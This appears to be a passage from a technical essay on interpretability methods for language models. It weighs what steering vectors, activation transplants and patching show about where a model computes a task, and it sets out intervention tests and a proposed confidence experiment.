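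The transplant could have failed even if the layer matters, because later layers could still read the damaged examples through attention, and the model may need correct information at several positions. Steering succeeded at this layer, but that does not show that the layer normally holds the task, since transplanting the model's own correct state there was not enough.

Shih and colleagues also removed the steering vector at a later layer than the one where they had added it. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they did this late in the network, so the vector had not started a process that continued without it. They also changed the output labels without changing the task. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them. The vector was therefore partly pushing the models towards particular words rather than towards the correct answer.

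Two edits can produce similar outputs through different internal changes. In a task where a model tracks a state through a series of moves, steering produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases in one version, while editing the state directly did so in 80%. Only 5.7 to 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used. Later layers might convert one change into the other, but the steering vector did not write the state directly.

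When steering and transplants work best at the same layers, that is only limited evidence about location. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied task vectors that steer a model even when projecting them through the unembedding does not reveal the answer. Transplants between differently worded prompts recovered little accuracy on average, between 0.10 and 0.30 depending on the model, but they worked well for some tasks, at the same layers where steering worked best. The paper takes this match as support for the view that the vectors redirect computation at bottlenecks. However, both methods change the same residual stream and rely on the same later layers, so the match may only show at which layers a change to the stream affects the later ones.

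### Results that would support a claim about computation

To show that a model computes a decision in a particular layer, researchers need several results that would not occur if the layer only carried the decision forward. For example, the layer might combine two inputs, such as a question and an answer, into a judgement.

| Intervention | If the layer only carries the judgement | If the layer computes it |
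|---|---|---|
| Transplant the incoming vector but pin the layer's additions to their old values | The judgement changes | The judgement stays the same |
| Transplant only the layer's additions | It stays the same | It changes |
| Change one ingredient just before the layer | It stays the same | It changes in a way that depends on the other ingredient |
| Make the same change just after the layer | It stays the same | It stays the same |
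| Erase the layer's additions together with any backups | It stays the same | The model loses it |

The pin in the first row is essential because, without it, transplanting the incoming vector would also supply the information from which the layer could compute the donor's judgement. Real models will rarely match either column exactly, because several layers may each compute part of the judgement.

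The state-tracking experiment is an example of the third row, since the effect of editing the state depended on the next move. In a stricter test, Shih and colleagues inserted a vector from a run that had continued differently. In one version of the task, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the donor's continuation in 20%, so it was usually applying the move to the inserted state rather than copying a finished result. When they looked for the connection that performs this update, they found that blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24%, so the same kind of computation can be concentrated in one trained model and spread out in another.

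Researchers could build a similar test for confidence from two questions, asking for the capitals of Australia and Canada, each followed by the answer "Canberra". They would leave the text unchanged but edit the vector at the answer, below the suspected layer, so that it represents "Ottawa". If later layers compare the answer with the question, confidence should fall for Australia and rise for Canada. General damage, or a direction that only lowers confidence, would not produce these opposite changes. Repeating the edit at higher layers would show where it stops affecting confidence, and patching the attention and feed-forward outputs around that depth would show which of them make the comparison. The test would need a model whose confidence normally distinguishes these answers, since some models lower their rating for any replacement answer, including the correct one.
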